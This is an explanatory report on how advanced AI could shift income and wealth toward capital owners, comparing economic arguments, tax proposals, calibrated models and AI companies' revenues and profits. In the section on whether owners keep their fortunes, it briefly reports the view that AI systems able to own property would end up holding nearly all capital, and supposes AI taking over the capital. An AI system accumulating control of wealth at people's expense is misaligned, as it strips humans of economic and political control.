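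Ownership of private companies, whose shares the public can't buy, is even more concentrated. Their share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to intangible assets such as secret technology. Outsiders struggle to judge what these assets are worth, so large investors who can do their own research will pay more for a company that owns them than the public would.

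If everyone faced the same tax rate, saved at the same rate, earned the same return and suffered no losses, income inequality would settle at a very high level, perhaps a Gini of 0.95. Every family would keep its place, as in the No Set Gauge scenario. Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing instead, because some people will save more than others and the rich will probably earn higher returns. If returns did not fall, a gap like the one between the 7% and 5% fortunes would widen forever. Today, new entrepreneurs overtake some old fortunes, but this would stop once AI systems did the work of entrepreneurs, because somebody would already own those systems.

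Trammell has since become less worried about unequal returns. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, he pointed out that, excluding tiny companies, private companies still made up well under 20% of the market value of US companies. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic would probably go public before long, and guessed that it would get easier for ordinary people to invest in the whole economy. If he is right, the widening of the wealth gap would have to come mainly from differences in saving.

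### Whether the labor share would fall to zero

The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but doubts that it would approach 100%. For the share to get that high while workers still earn something, capital would have to grow without limit, so one more machine would have to return more than investors demand no matter how many already exist. Investors might want 3% a year for waiting, plus enough to cover the machine's loss of value. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, it has to earn 33%. Once new machines earn less than that, perhaps because land or energy has become scarce, accumulation stops. Albrecht thinks capital's share might then settle at 70% or 80%.

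Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy would meet that threshold, since its capital earns 50% a year before wear and tear, but they assumed that figure rather than measured it. Obsolescence may also slow accumulation less than Albrecht suggests. A chip loses value mainly because the same money now buys a better one, so total computing power can keep growing while old chips get cheaper. The blogger Zvi objects in *Dos Capital* that it makes little sense to ask how easily capital can replace labor in a scenario where it already has.

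Even if capital received 70% of output, its owners might keep much less after depreciation. On Albrecht's figures, $30 of every $33 that capital earns replaces lost value, and only $3 is net income. If capital received $70 of every $100 of output and workers received $30, owners would keep about $6. Capital's share of net income, which determines concentration in Moll and colleagues' simple model, would then be under 20%. Albrecht's middle scenario could therefore be far less unequal than full automation, but only if most capital lost value as fast as AI chips do.

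Others expect people to keep paying for human work. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson notes that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and about 1% did two centuries later. New and better-paid jobs replaced farm work, and Thompson expects this to happen again because people value things that other people make, including art and podcasts.

Trammell and Patel partly accept this. In a note added in January 2026, they wrote that by "full automation" they mean human labor is no longer necessary, and that people might still work, perhaps for very high wages. In the interview with Patel, Trammell called the effect on capital's share ambiguous. If people quickly get all the machine-made goods they want, those goods become so cheap that most spending goes to services provided by people, and labor's share could stay high.

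Trammell still thinks a falling labor share is more likely, because machines also make new kinds of goods. He imagined a Mongolian centuries ago predicting that once horses, yogurt and yurts became plentiful, people would spend all their money on singers. Instead, people found many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. A few very rich people could also push the labor share down. Someone who wants ever more machines, for instance to explore space, will save more than someone satisfied with a comfortable life and human company. The saver eventually owns most of the wealth, and the economy increasingly produces what the saver wants.

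### Whether owners and their heirs would keep their fortunes

Zvi agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's premises but finds several of their unstated assumptions implausible: that humans stay in control, that they continue to own most of the capital, and that governments protect property of any size, even a galaxy. If AI systems could own property, Zvi expects they would invest better than people and end up with nearly all of it. If they couldn't, they would have trouble doing business at all. Stratechery's Thompson also finds it odd to imagine such capable AI under the property laws of 2025, and thinks people's ideas about ownership would change as goods became abundant.

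These objections cast doubt on the scenario, but they don't make an equal outcome more likely. If AI systems took over the capital, the division of wealth among people would hardly matter. If people kept control but rewrote property law, the outcome would depend on who rewrote it.

Trammell and Patel discuss whether ordinary people would keep political power once the economy no longer needed their work. They argue that power can also come from the ability to do damage, which may remain widespread, and that societies could find ways to preserve democracy, much as people started going to the gym when their jobs stopped giving them exercise. Zvi replies that people would also lose the leverage that comes from being able to do damage, along with their control over the state.

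Property rights alone have not kept past fortunes together. Heirs spent them or invested badly, and founders gave them to foundations that spent the money. Patel also suggested in the interview that before index funds existed, a family could not easily own a slice of the whole economy, so it fell behind if it missed the few companies that produced most of the growth. Trammell and Patel expect AI and changes in law to make fortunes last longer. Trusts that stop heirs from spending their inheritance are already easier to set up than they used to be, and people may live much longer. Zvi thinks that in such a world the rich would not die of old age, which would preserve their fortunes but leave no inheritances to tax.

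Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind who took part in the interview, was less sure that the rich would keep accumulating wealth. He said many tycoons had wanted admiration as well as money, and had spent their fortunes on things like libraries. Trammell answered that wealth would still concentrate even if only a few people never stopped saving, because they would eventually own the most.

But longer-lasting fortunes might not increase concentration by themselves. In Moll and colleagues' simple model, if every household became less likely to lose its wealth, people would supply more capital, and the return would fall enough that the tail of the wealth distribution got no thicker. The same families would stay at the top for longer, though. For concentration to rise, the largest fortunes would have to become safer than the rest, which could happen if only the rich used such trusts.

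### The case for a global capital tax

Trammell and Patel recommend a high tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, and call it essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They admit that it would slow growth, because it would discourage saving in an economy that grows by accumulating capital. But governments would no longer need to let people keep large incomes to reward hard work. The tax would also have to be global. If capital earned 5% a year and investors put all new money into a low-tax country, that country would have twice as much capital as a rival that started out equally wealthy in about a decade. If capital earned 100% a year, this would take no more than a year.

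Albrecht argues that global coordination would not be enough, because investors who cannot move their money abroad can still save less. If they insist on the same return after tax, the capital stock will shrink until its return before tax has risen enough to cover the tax. Workers then have less equipment and earn lower wages, so they pay for the tax. Albrecht sees a contradiction because the scenario needs people to supply capital very readily, which is also the condition under which a capital tax falls on workers.

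In Moll and colleagues' model, people supply capital less readily, so owners bear part of the tax and a higher tax rate reduces concentration. Zvi adds that Albrecht's argument is about wages and ignores what the tax could pay for. A government could use the revenue to make up for lower wages, and a further fall in wages would matter much less once they were a tiny part of income. Albrecht's objection is stronger during a transition, while most people still live on their wages.

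Albrecht mentions taxes on consumption or land as alternatives to a capital tax for remedying low living standards. Trammell and Patel reply that natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, so taxing them could not raise more than that. They are more open to a consumption tax, and added in January that a flat one, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would not discourage saving in an economy where capital can grow on its own. Such a tax could make spending more equal, but if large fortunes earn higher returns, ownership would still end up in very few hands.

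In June, Trammell suggested combining the two aims by having the government raise money through a broad tax, perhaps on consumption, and use it to buy shares for everyone. This resembles Altman's American Equity Fund, except that companies would sell their shares instead of handing them over.

How much redistribution people want depends on whether they object to poverty or to inequality itself. Zvi is content for some people to own galaxies if everyone else is rich by today's standards, and thinks a very small tax could pay for everyone else's share in such a wealthy economy. But Zvi also worries that great wealth turns into political power, which is Trammell and Patel's main reason for spreading ownership as well as income. Trammell and Patel worry that the country that attracts the most capital could outgrow all the others and ignore any global agreement. Zvi thinks the major powers could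 enforce a capital tax on Earth if they wanted to, but doubts that voters would still be able to make them.

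## Calibrated models: the estimated effect on wage and wealth inequality

Theory alone isn't enough to determine how much AI would widen inequality or how much a capital tax would cost, so economists estimate these amounts with calibrated models. They choose a model's parameters so that it reproduces known facts about a real economy, such as the spread of wages, who owns shares and the usual return on capital. They then change one thing, such as the share of tasks that machines can do, and calculate the effect on wages and wealth. Some parameters come from household surveys, some from earlier research, and some are assumptions about the future.

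### The IMF study of the United Kingdom

Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), fitted Moll and colleagues' model to British data. They used the Wealth and Assets Survey, which records people's earnings, jobs and assets. Their sample covers 28,588 employees in 14,780 households between April 2016 and March 2020. It leaves out entrepreneurs and the self-employed, so it misses many of the people who might make a fortune from AI.

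They measured exposure with an existing index of how far AI's abilities overlap with those each job needs. They counted the highest-scoring occupations, together making up to 30% of all hours worked, as exposed. About 60% of workers at the 90th income percentile work in these occupations, compared with 15% at the 10th. Earlier automation had the opposite pattern. Nearly half of the lowest-income workers did mostly routine work that machines and software could take over, compared with fewer than a fifth of high-income workers.

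In the model, AI affects households in three ways. The displacement effect lowers pay for people whose tasks machines take over, the productivity effect raises everyone's pay, and capital owners earn a higher return because companies need more capital.

Rockall and colleagues treat each percentile of the income distribution as a separate industry that its workers cannot leave. Pay in that industry depends on total output and on the share of the work that people still do. If output rises by 10.6%, workers who keep all their tasks get a 10.6% raise, while those who lose more than about a tenth of their tasks take a pay cut.

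The study assumes an AI shock that raises the capital share by 5.5 percentage points between 2014 and 2048, as much as the share rose between 1980 and 2014. It therefore estimates who would gain or lose from a shock of that size, not how large the shock will be. In the table, one Gini point is 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1.

| | Routine automation | AI, main scenario | AI complements some workers | Same, with higher productivity | Companies choose how much AI to adopt |
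|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage Gini (points) | +2.05 | −1.73 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −3.91 |
| Wealth Gini (points) | +6.89 | +7.18 | +7.16 | +7.16 | +13.67 |
| Capital share (points) | +5.5 | +5.5 | +5.5 | +5.5 | +10.2 |
| Output | +9.6% | +10.6% | +10.6% | +12.2% | +20.7% |
| Average wage | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% | +1.6% | −0.5% |

In the main scenario, AI narrows the wage gap because it mostly replaces well-paid work, while low-paid workers share in the higher output. Wealth still becomes more concentrated because high earners own most of the capital. Suppose a manager earns £120,000 and has £1.5 million in shares. A 5% pay cut costs the manager £6,000 a year, but a one-percentage-point rise in the return on the shares adds £15,000, for a net gain of £9,000. A colleague with the same salary and £100,000 in shares gains only £1,000 from the higher return and ends up £5,000 worse off. Only a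 tenth of households in the model can invest in business capital, so many well-paid employees would be in the colleague's position.

Output rises by 10.6% but the average wage rises by only 0.2%, so almost all of the additional output goes to owners of capital, who need part of it to replace worn-out equipment.

AI might also make some workers more productive instead of replacing them. A second index suggests this is more likely in better-paid jobs, up to about the 80th percentile. When Rockall and colleagues include this effect, high earners lose less pay and the wage gap barely narrows. Low-paid workers do worse than before, partly because the method raises some industries' share of total spending, which necessarily lowers the share of others. If AI also raises productivity across the economy, every group of workers gains, but both Gini coefficients change by the same amounts as before.

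The effects are largest when companies choose how much AI to adopt. Replacing a highly paid worker saves more than replacing a low-paid one, so companies adopt AI faster than they adopted earlier machines. The rise in wealth inequality nearly doubles. For this version, Rockall and colleagues assumed that the cost of adopting AI falls by 80%, as the quality-adjusted price of industrial robots in Britain did between 1980 and 2014.

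### The cost of a 15% capital tax

Rockall and colleagues then added a 15% tax on capital to the version in which companies choose, with the revenue divided equally among all households. The tax lowers the wealth Gini by 3.7 points, undoing about a quarter of the rise from AI. It also lowers the wage Gini by 3.4 points once the payments are included. But output is 26.9% lower and average wages 11.8% lower than without the tax. The lowest-paid workers are still better off, because the payments exceed the wages they lose, but the average worker is worse off. After routine automation, the same tax lowers output by 15.5%.

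These are very large costs for a tax that raises 5.6% of GDP. One reason is that the 15% applies to everything companies pay to use capital, including the cost of replacing old equipment. In the calibration, capital loses 5% of its value a year and earns about 6.5% after covering that loss, so the tax takes about 1.7% of the capital's value each year, or roughly a quarter of the owners' net return. Another reason is that the tax covers all capital, not just AI.

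The economy is more sensitive to such a tax after AI because about half of all income then goes to capital, up from about 42%. If savers insist on the same return after tax, a 15% higher cost of capital lowers output by about 13%, compared with 10% before AI. Companies also adopt less AI, which lowers output a little further.

Even so, the study's other figures suggest that 26.9% is too high for the fall in output. The tax raises the labor share from about 48% to just under 50%, so an 11.8% fall in the average wage (the labor share times output per worker) implies that output falls by about 15%. The reported tax revenue also fits a 15% fall. The equation for output under the tax contains an extra term that lowers productivity even if the capital stock stays the same, which may explain the gap. A 26.9% fall would leave output about 12% below its level before AI, while a 15% fall would leave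 it slightly above.

How much the capital stock shrinks also depends on how the government uses the revenue. In the model, the government hands it out as cash, and nobody makes up for the lost investment. If the government bought shares for everyone instead, as Trammell suggested, the capital stock would shrink less.

### A wealth tax that transfers shares

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a tax that transfers shares to the state. The simulation follows 2,000 households while machines take over nearly all tasks. Some households earn higher returns than others year after year, which concentrates wealth. With no taxes, the wealth Gini settles at about 0.63 and the top 1% own 24% of household wealth. A wealth tax of 2% a year lowers the Gini to about 0.15, while a 30% income tax that funds a basic income lowers it only to 0.58.

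The wealth tax is only slightly heavier than the IMF study's capital tax, which took about 1.7% of capital's value a year, but it lowers the wealth Gini by more than ten times as much. Much of the difference probably arises because households pay partly in shares, which the state accepts at book value (their value in the company's accounts). As a result, nobody has to sell in a hurry, share prices don't fall, and companies keep their capital. Over time the state accumulates a majority stake, so the Gini of 0.15 describes only how evenly households divide the wealth they still own. Wossnig allows for tax avoidance and for people moving wealth abroad, but treats the result as an upper limit on what a real tax could do.

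Inequality before tax depends mainly on how much returns differ between households. Wossnig uses a standard deviation of five percentage points, based on earlier research. The untaxed Gini would be 0.44 with three points and 0.75 with seven. The weak result for basic income is also a poor guide to living standards, since a household that spends the whole payment lives better without becoming any wealthier.

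In a second version, AI companies charge well above their costs and keep a quarter of the value that AI and people produce together in cognitive work, or about 13% of national output. If the companies' owners live in the country, as they mostly do in the United States, its wealth Gini settles at about 0.60. If they live abroad, as they would for Britain, it settles at 0.54, because British statistics exclude the people who gain most. The foreign owners reinvest their profits and eventually hold about 69% of Britain's capital. That share would fall to zero if they spent all the profits on British goods instead.

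Ordinary corporate tax collects almost nothing from foreign AI owners in this version, because their British customers deduct the license fees. A 10% levy on AI revenue in Britain raises 3.7% of output. All these amounts depend on the assumed markup, which Wossnig calls illustrative. The simulation also divides the rent among shareholders in proportion to what they already own, so nobody becomes a billionaire by founding an AI company. As a result, the top 1%'s share is about the same whether the owners live at home or abroad.

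### Taxes on the people who build AI

Jackson and Kanik's model predicts that pay will fall for replaceable workers and rise for those who build AI. They ask what tax on the builders would compensate the replaceable workers, and find that it depends on the goal of the tax. The table applies their formulas to one of their simplest examples, in which the two groups are equal in number and start on the same pay.

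| AI productivity (1 = when adoption begins) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.25 | 2.13 | 5.05 |
| Replaceable workers' pay before transfers | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| AI builders' pay before tax | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 10.00 |
| Tax on builders that keeps the others' income at its old level | 0% | 21% | 25% | 19% | 9% |
| Tax on builders that keeps both groups' incomes equal | 0% | 25% | 38% | 47% | 50% |

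The tax needed to keep replaceable workers from losing income peaks at 25% and then falls, because the builders' pay keeps growing while the replaceable workers' losses can't exceed their original pay. Sharing the gains equally requires a tax that keeps rising.

If a single company controls AI, the government could tax its profit instead. At first that profit is too small to cover the workers' losses. In Jackson and Kanik's example, a tax on profit alone covers them only once AI is nearly six times as productive as when adoption began. The monopolist also limits how much AI it supplies, which narrows the pay gap but leaves less to share. With suitable transfers, both groups of workers would do better under competition.

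None of these taxes on pay lowers output, because Jackson and Kanik assume that people work the same amount whatever their after-tax pay. That may be reasonable at 9%, but at 47% some engineers would probably work less or move abroad. The model also leaves out capital, since AI is made only with labor, so it can be used to study how to share gains among workers but not what would happen to wealth. Its parameters are illustrative rather than estimated from household data.

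### A model in which average consumption can fall

Before taxes, all of the AI scenarios so far raise output. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026), automation can also make the average household poorer. "Incomplete markets" means that people can't insure themselves against losing the value of their skills, so they have to rely on savings. Households in the model are either high-skilled or low-skilled and can move between the two groups. Bayraktar compares two sets of assumptions about automation.

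| Compared with no automation (= 1) | Adverse case | Productivity-led case |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Average consumption | 0.49 | 1.18 |
| High-skilled worker's pay | 1.42 | 1.89 |
| Low-skilled worker's pay | 0.22 | 0.74 |

Companies automate even in the adverse case because each one saves on wages and ignores the effect on the wider economy. Much of the harm in this case comes from two assumptions. The first is that automation makes it harder for workers to become high-skilled and easier to lose that position. If automation had no effect on these moves, average consumption at the same level of automation would be 0.71 instead of 0.49, and if it helped people move up, consumption would be 0.93. The second is that automation makes existing equipment obsolete, so capital loses about 19% of its value a year instead of 6%. More than a third of output then goes to replacing capital.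 Bayraktar had no direct estimate of either effect.

In the productivity-led case, average consumption rises by 18%, but it falls by 17% among low-skilled households with little wealth. These households lose pay and own too little capital to gain much from higher profits.

In the adverse case, a moderate tax on automation reduces automation by a quarter and raises average consumption by 25%. In the productivity-led case, a tax high enough to stop automation would lower consumption by 15%. The IMF study's finding that redistribution is expensive therefore depends on its assumption that automation makes the economy more productive overall.

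Bayraktar also estimated which case is closer to the United States today and placed the country near the boundary, slightly on the adverse side. But the estimate uses assumed values for how much AI changes workers' incomes, and small changes to those values reverse the result.

### Shocks larger than any in the data

Bayraktar's two cases start from the same economy, with the same output, capital and pay before automation. Data from before AI therefore fit both equally well and can't show which one will happen. The cases differ in how much automation raises productivity, replaces low-skilled work, helps high-skilled workers, makes equipment obsolete and costs to adopt. Anyone calibrating the model can only take those numbers from other technologies or assume them.

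The IMF study is more closely tied to past data. Its model reproduces the change in British wages between 1980 and 2014 fairly well, except that the lowest-paid workers did better than it predicts, perhaps because of the minimum wage. But this tests the model on routine automation. Rockall and colleagues apply the same mechanism to AI and change mainly which workers it replaces. People in the model can't change occupations, lose their jobs altogether or find work in occupations that AI creates. When Rockall and colleagues assumed larger or smaller shifts toward capital, the effects on different wage groups became more or less unequal, but the general pattern stayed the same.

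Their shock is also small compared with what AI company leaders expect. An increase in output of 10.6% over 34 years is about 0.3% a year. Growth of 10% a year, the low end of Amodei's range, would make the economy about 25 times as large over the same period. The IMF results can't simply be scaled up to match, because the effects are not proportional to the size of the shock. In Moll and colleagues' formula, concentration rises faster as labor's share gets small, and in Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages can rise and then suddenly collapse. No country has come close to such a collapse, so past data on wages and wealth don't help predict when one would happen.

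## Industry evidence: whether a few AI companies will keep the profits

In most of the models so far, AI sells for about what it costs to provide. Wossnig's second simulation adds a markup, but only as an illustration. If real companies could charge that much above their costs, large profits would go to shareholders, and automation might no longer raise the average wage. AI companies' prices and accounts give some idea of how likely that is.

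### Why one developer might pull ahead

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) start from the fact that a developer spends a great deal to train a model but very little each time somebody uses it. Google spent an estimated $130 million on computing power to train Gemini Ultra in 2023. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) from GPT-4o, which was probably close to the cost of producing them.

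This cost structure favors big sellers through economies of scale. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each job costs $2 to run. A developer that sells a billion jobs breaks even at $3 each, while one that sells 100 million needs $12. The larger developer can profitably undercut the smaller one by charging $4. Developers also benefit from economies of scope, because they can spread the training cost over many industries when one model can edit text, plan a holiday and check computer code.

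Training has also become more expensive. Spending on computing power for the most advanced models roughly tripled each year for 15 years. Suppose customers pay developers a total of $30 billion a year beyond running costs, and each developer must spend $5 billion a year to keep up. The market can then support six developers. If the necessary spending triples but the $30 billion only doubles, the market can support four.

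Korinek and Vipra could not tell whether costs or revenue would grow faster. In the year to September 2026, the combined quarterly revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI grew more than fivefold. Anthropic's rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI's almost tripled to $10 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. If training costs only tripled, the market probably had room for more developers at the end of that year than at the start.

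User data could give the leader a further advantage, because more users produce more data, which improves the model and attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra think this loop is weaker for AI models than for search engines or social networks, because user data isn't the main source of improvement. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that a company with less data can catch up if each additional batch of data helps less than the one before. A person who uses ChatGPT also gains little when others join, unlike a member of a social network.

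*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives the data loop more weight. In its model, the market tends toward a single seller once usage improves an AI system strongly enough relative to how quickly the data goes out of date. Below that threshold, several companies can compete. The paper argues that AI was below the threshold when developers trained mainly on public text, and that training on people's feedback and AI-generated data pushes it above.

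Chips and skilled people are scarce too. In early 2024 the bank Wells Fargo estimated that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-center graphics chips. Researchers prefer to work where there is plenty of computing power, so a new company has to pay extra to hire them away from the leading companies.

The last part of the argument, which is specific to AI, is that a developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster. Suppose one company is six months ahead, and its private tools let it do 18 months' worth of research in a year while its rival does a little over 14. After a year the lead has grown to nearly ten months. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop and think it could eventually create a monopoly, provided that further progress doesn't become harder too quickly. The loop is weaker if the leader sells its best model, because rivals can then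 use it in their own research.

So far, neither loop has kept one company in the lead. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products built on OpenAI's models, together received 69% of spending on generative AI. A year later, OpenAI still had far more users than its rivals. But in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic overtook it in revenue. Dina notes that the gap is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. The market could still be winner-take-most, since a new winner can replace an old one in such a market.

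### Superstar firms and the labor share

Concentration can lower the labor share even if each company keeps paying the same percentage of the value it adds as wages. Suppose ordinary companies pay 70%, and a few very productive "superstar" companies pay 40%. If the superstars grow from 20% to 50% of the industry's value added, the industry's labor share falls from 64% to 55%.

In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues tested this idea on data from before modern AI. Using US Economic Census records since 1982, they found that the labor share fell most in the industries where sales became most concentrated. Most of the decline came from sales moving toward companies with low labor shares, rather than from a typical company paying out less of its income as wages. They found similar patterns in other countries.

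These findings don't prove that superstars overcharge. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on bottlenecks in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that an efficient company may win customers by offering a better deal. In that case, customers gain from concentration even as workers' share of income falls. A high market share is therefore weak evidence of a rent unless prices are also well above costs.

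In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (2024), Babina, Fedyk and colleagues studied companies that use AI, measuring each company's investment in AI by the AI skills on its employees' résumés. Companies that invested more grew faster in sales, employment and market value, mainly because they developed more new products. The growth was mostly among companies that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated.

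The data come from before ChatGPT, when using AI usually meant hiring specialists, which large companies could afford more easily. A small business can now rent a capable model for a few dollars, so the advantage of size may have shrunk. Still, the study raises the possibility that large companies that use AI will keep much of the gain, even if AI developers compete away their own profits.

### Rivalry and falling prices

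Korinek and Vipra's own evidence shows how quickly a lead can disappear. Their first draft, from September 2023, described a market dominated by OpenAI's GPT-4. Just over a year later, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons of answers, people preferred the top-ranked model to the second-ranked one about 55% of the time, and to the fourth-ranked one about 58% of the time. Elon Musk's company xAI reached third place within 17 months of its founding.

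Prices also fell quickly. Between March 2023 and late 2024, OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% while improving its models. Korinek and Vipra report that many observers thought the leading developers barely covered their running costs.

The costs that favor a monopoly also explain these low prices. In the earlier example, each job costs $2 to run. Once two developers have each spent $1 billion training equally good models, either gains from any sale above $2. Each therefore has a reason to undercut the other until the price is close to $2, and neither recovers its $1 billion. Economists call this Bertrand competition. It can't continue forever, because investors will eventually stop paying for training. Many digital platforms also lost money for years, until most failed and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

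Open-weight models also limit what AI companies can charge, because anyone with the necessary computers can run one. Suppose an open-weight model can answer a customer's question for 10 cents, and a closed model gives a better answer that saves another 5 cents of staff time. Nobody will pay more than 15 cents for the closed model. Once an open-weight model becomes equally good, the limit falls to 10 cents. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a closed model's developer has only those months to charge extra. If training costs $3 billion and the lead lasts six months, the developer must earn $500 million a month above running costs to get its money back.

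Some companies have good reasons to give models away. Meta earns its money from advertising, so releasing its Llama models for free cost it little. Chipmakers gain when models are cheap, since customers can then spend more on computing power. The chipmaker Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

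Safety concerns could remove this limit on prices. Korinek and Vipra point out that open release may stop being acceptable if models become dangerous enough. The policies they suggest for keeping the market competitive, such as making developers share research results, could raise the same safety concerns.

A closed model may also keep its customers after rivals catch up. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, puts Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, at 54% of the market for business coding. It estimates that a lead on standard tests halves in six to 12 months, but that customers are slow to leave because they have built the tool into their testing systems and compliance procedures. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that the number of businesses spending more than $1 million a year with Anthropic doubled to over 1,000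 between February and April 2026, and considers this a sign of pricing power.

Anthropic's later results support this only in part. According to Nolan, lower prices for new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. If customers had bought the same amount without these reductions, revenue would have been about 3% higher. Anthropic's prices therefore fell much less steeply than OpenAI's did in 2023 and 2024. But OpenAI has since won back business with price cuts that The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) calls aggressive, so the pressure on Anthropic may grow.

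### Profits along the supply chain

An AI company's customers ultimately pay for a chain of suppliers. Chipmakers sell to cloud companies, which rent computing power to model developers, which sell access to businesses and consumers. Any company in this chain could earn excess profits if the others had no alternative to it. The table compares a chipmaker and two developers in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia's quarter ended on October 25, and the others' ended on September 30. Adjusted figures exclude stock-based pay and, for Anthropic, some charitable costs.

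| | Nvidia | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $115.8 billion | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since previous quarter | 20% | 47% | almost 50% |
| Operating profit | $77.5 billion | −$0.6 billion | not published |
| Adjusted operating profit | – | about $2.5 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Profit per $100 of revenue | $67 | −$3, or $15 adjusted | −$109 adjusted |

**Chipmakers.** Nvidia makes by far the most money of the three. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that data centers accounted for 93% of its sales, and that about $75 of every $100 in sales was left after the direct costs of its products. The operating profit in the table comes from AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026). At that rate, Nvidia would earn about $310 billion a year, or roughly 1% of US GDP, although it sells to the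 whole world. By comparison, Wossnig's AI companies keep about 13% of national output.

Nvidia also fits the description of a superstar company. Its operating expenses, which include the pay of its engineers and sales staff, came to about $9 billion. Even if all of that were pay, it would be only about a tenth of pay and operating profit combined. When spending moves from a typical employer to Nvidia, labor's share of income falls.

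Nvidia's profit may not stay this high. About $60 billion of its quarterly revenue came from the largest cloud operators, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design their own AI chips. Anthropic has arranged to use five gigawatts' worth of Google's chips, according to Futurum Group. Nvidia expects its margin after direct costs to fall from about 75% to 71–72% next quarter. It has also raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion, so a fall in demand would be expensive. For now, customers pay several times what the chips cost to make.

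**Cloud companies'** AI profits are harder to measure because they are mixed with profits from other businesses. OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 give some idea of their AI revenue. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had $13 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, with close to half of those costs paid to Microsoft. Microsoft therefore received more from OpenAI than OpenAI received from all its customers. Much of that money would have gone on chips, buildings and electricity, so the payments don't show how much profit Microsoft made.

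Cloud companies also own stakes in the developers they supply. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a filing in which Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in a single quarter. Amazon could therefore gain whether the profits go to computing or to models, though the shares could lose value again. Korinek and Vipra worry that a cloud company with its own models could cut off a developer that depends on it. They also think such a company may sell its models for less, because it has no reason to charge itself a markup on computing.

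**Model developers.** Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million is a poor measure of whether its business is profitable, because it includes about $2 billion in non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The company mainly blames the loss on expensive short-term contracts for computing power, so part of what its customers pay is going to suppliers with spare capacity.

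OpenAI's losses are much larger. Its adjusted loss leaves out a further $2.6 billion in share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on The Wall Street Journal. Revenue grew by $3.3 billion from the second quarter, while adjusted costs grew by about $4.1 billion. The loss per dollar of revenue still shrank, from $1.50 to $1.09, because costs were already much higher than revenue. OpenAI is trying to catch up with Anthropic in sales to businesses and has started showing ads to its chatbot users, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

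Both developers' future profits depend heavily on what they pay for computing power. Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150–175 billion in expected computing payments outside that total. Anthropic expects long-term capacity to be cheaper than what it rents now. It could keep more of each dollar of revenue if sales grow as fast as it hopes, but it will owe the committed money either way.

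**Businesses that use AI.** Anthropic and OpenAI together received about $27 billion from customers in the quarter, a rate of roughly $108 billion a year. That is less than 0.4% of US GDP, and some of it came from other countries. Neither company's accounts include what its customers gained, which could be many times what they paid or, for some, nothing.

If the businesses that buy AI gain from it, the benefit may go no further than their shareholders. Barr cautioned that competition between AI companies would not reduce inequality by itself, because labor and capital markets also affect who receives the gains. Suppose an insurer saves $100 million by using AI. If other insurers do the same and compete for policyholders, premiums fall. If the insurer has few competitors, or uses AI better than they do, it can keep the money. AI developers can also favor some customers over others. OpenAI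 gave a few companies, including Morgan Stanley and the language-learning service Duolingo, early access to GPT-4.

### What would distinguish a lasting rent from a costly race

Large losses are compatible with either outcome. A developer may be losing money because competition has pushed prices down permanently, or because it is spending heavily to become one of the few survivors. Investors seem to expect the second, since OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. They could be wrong, as they were about many early internet companies.

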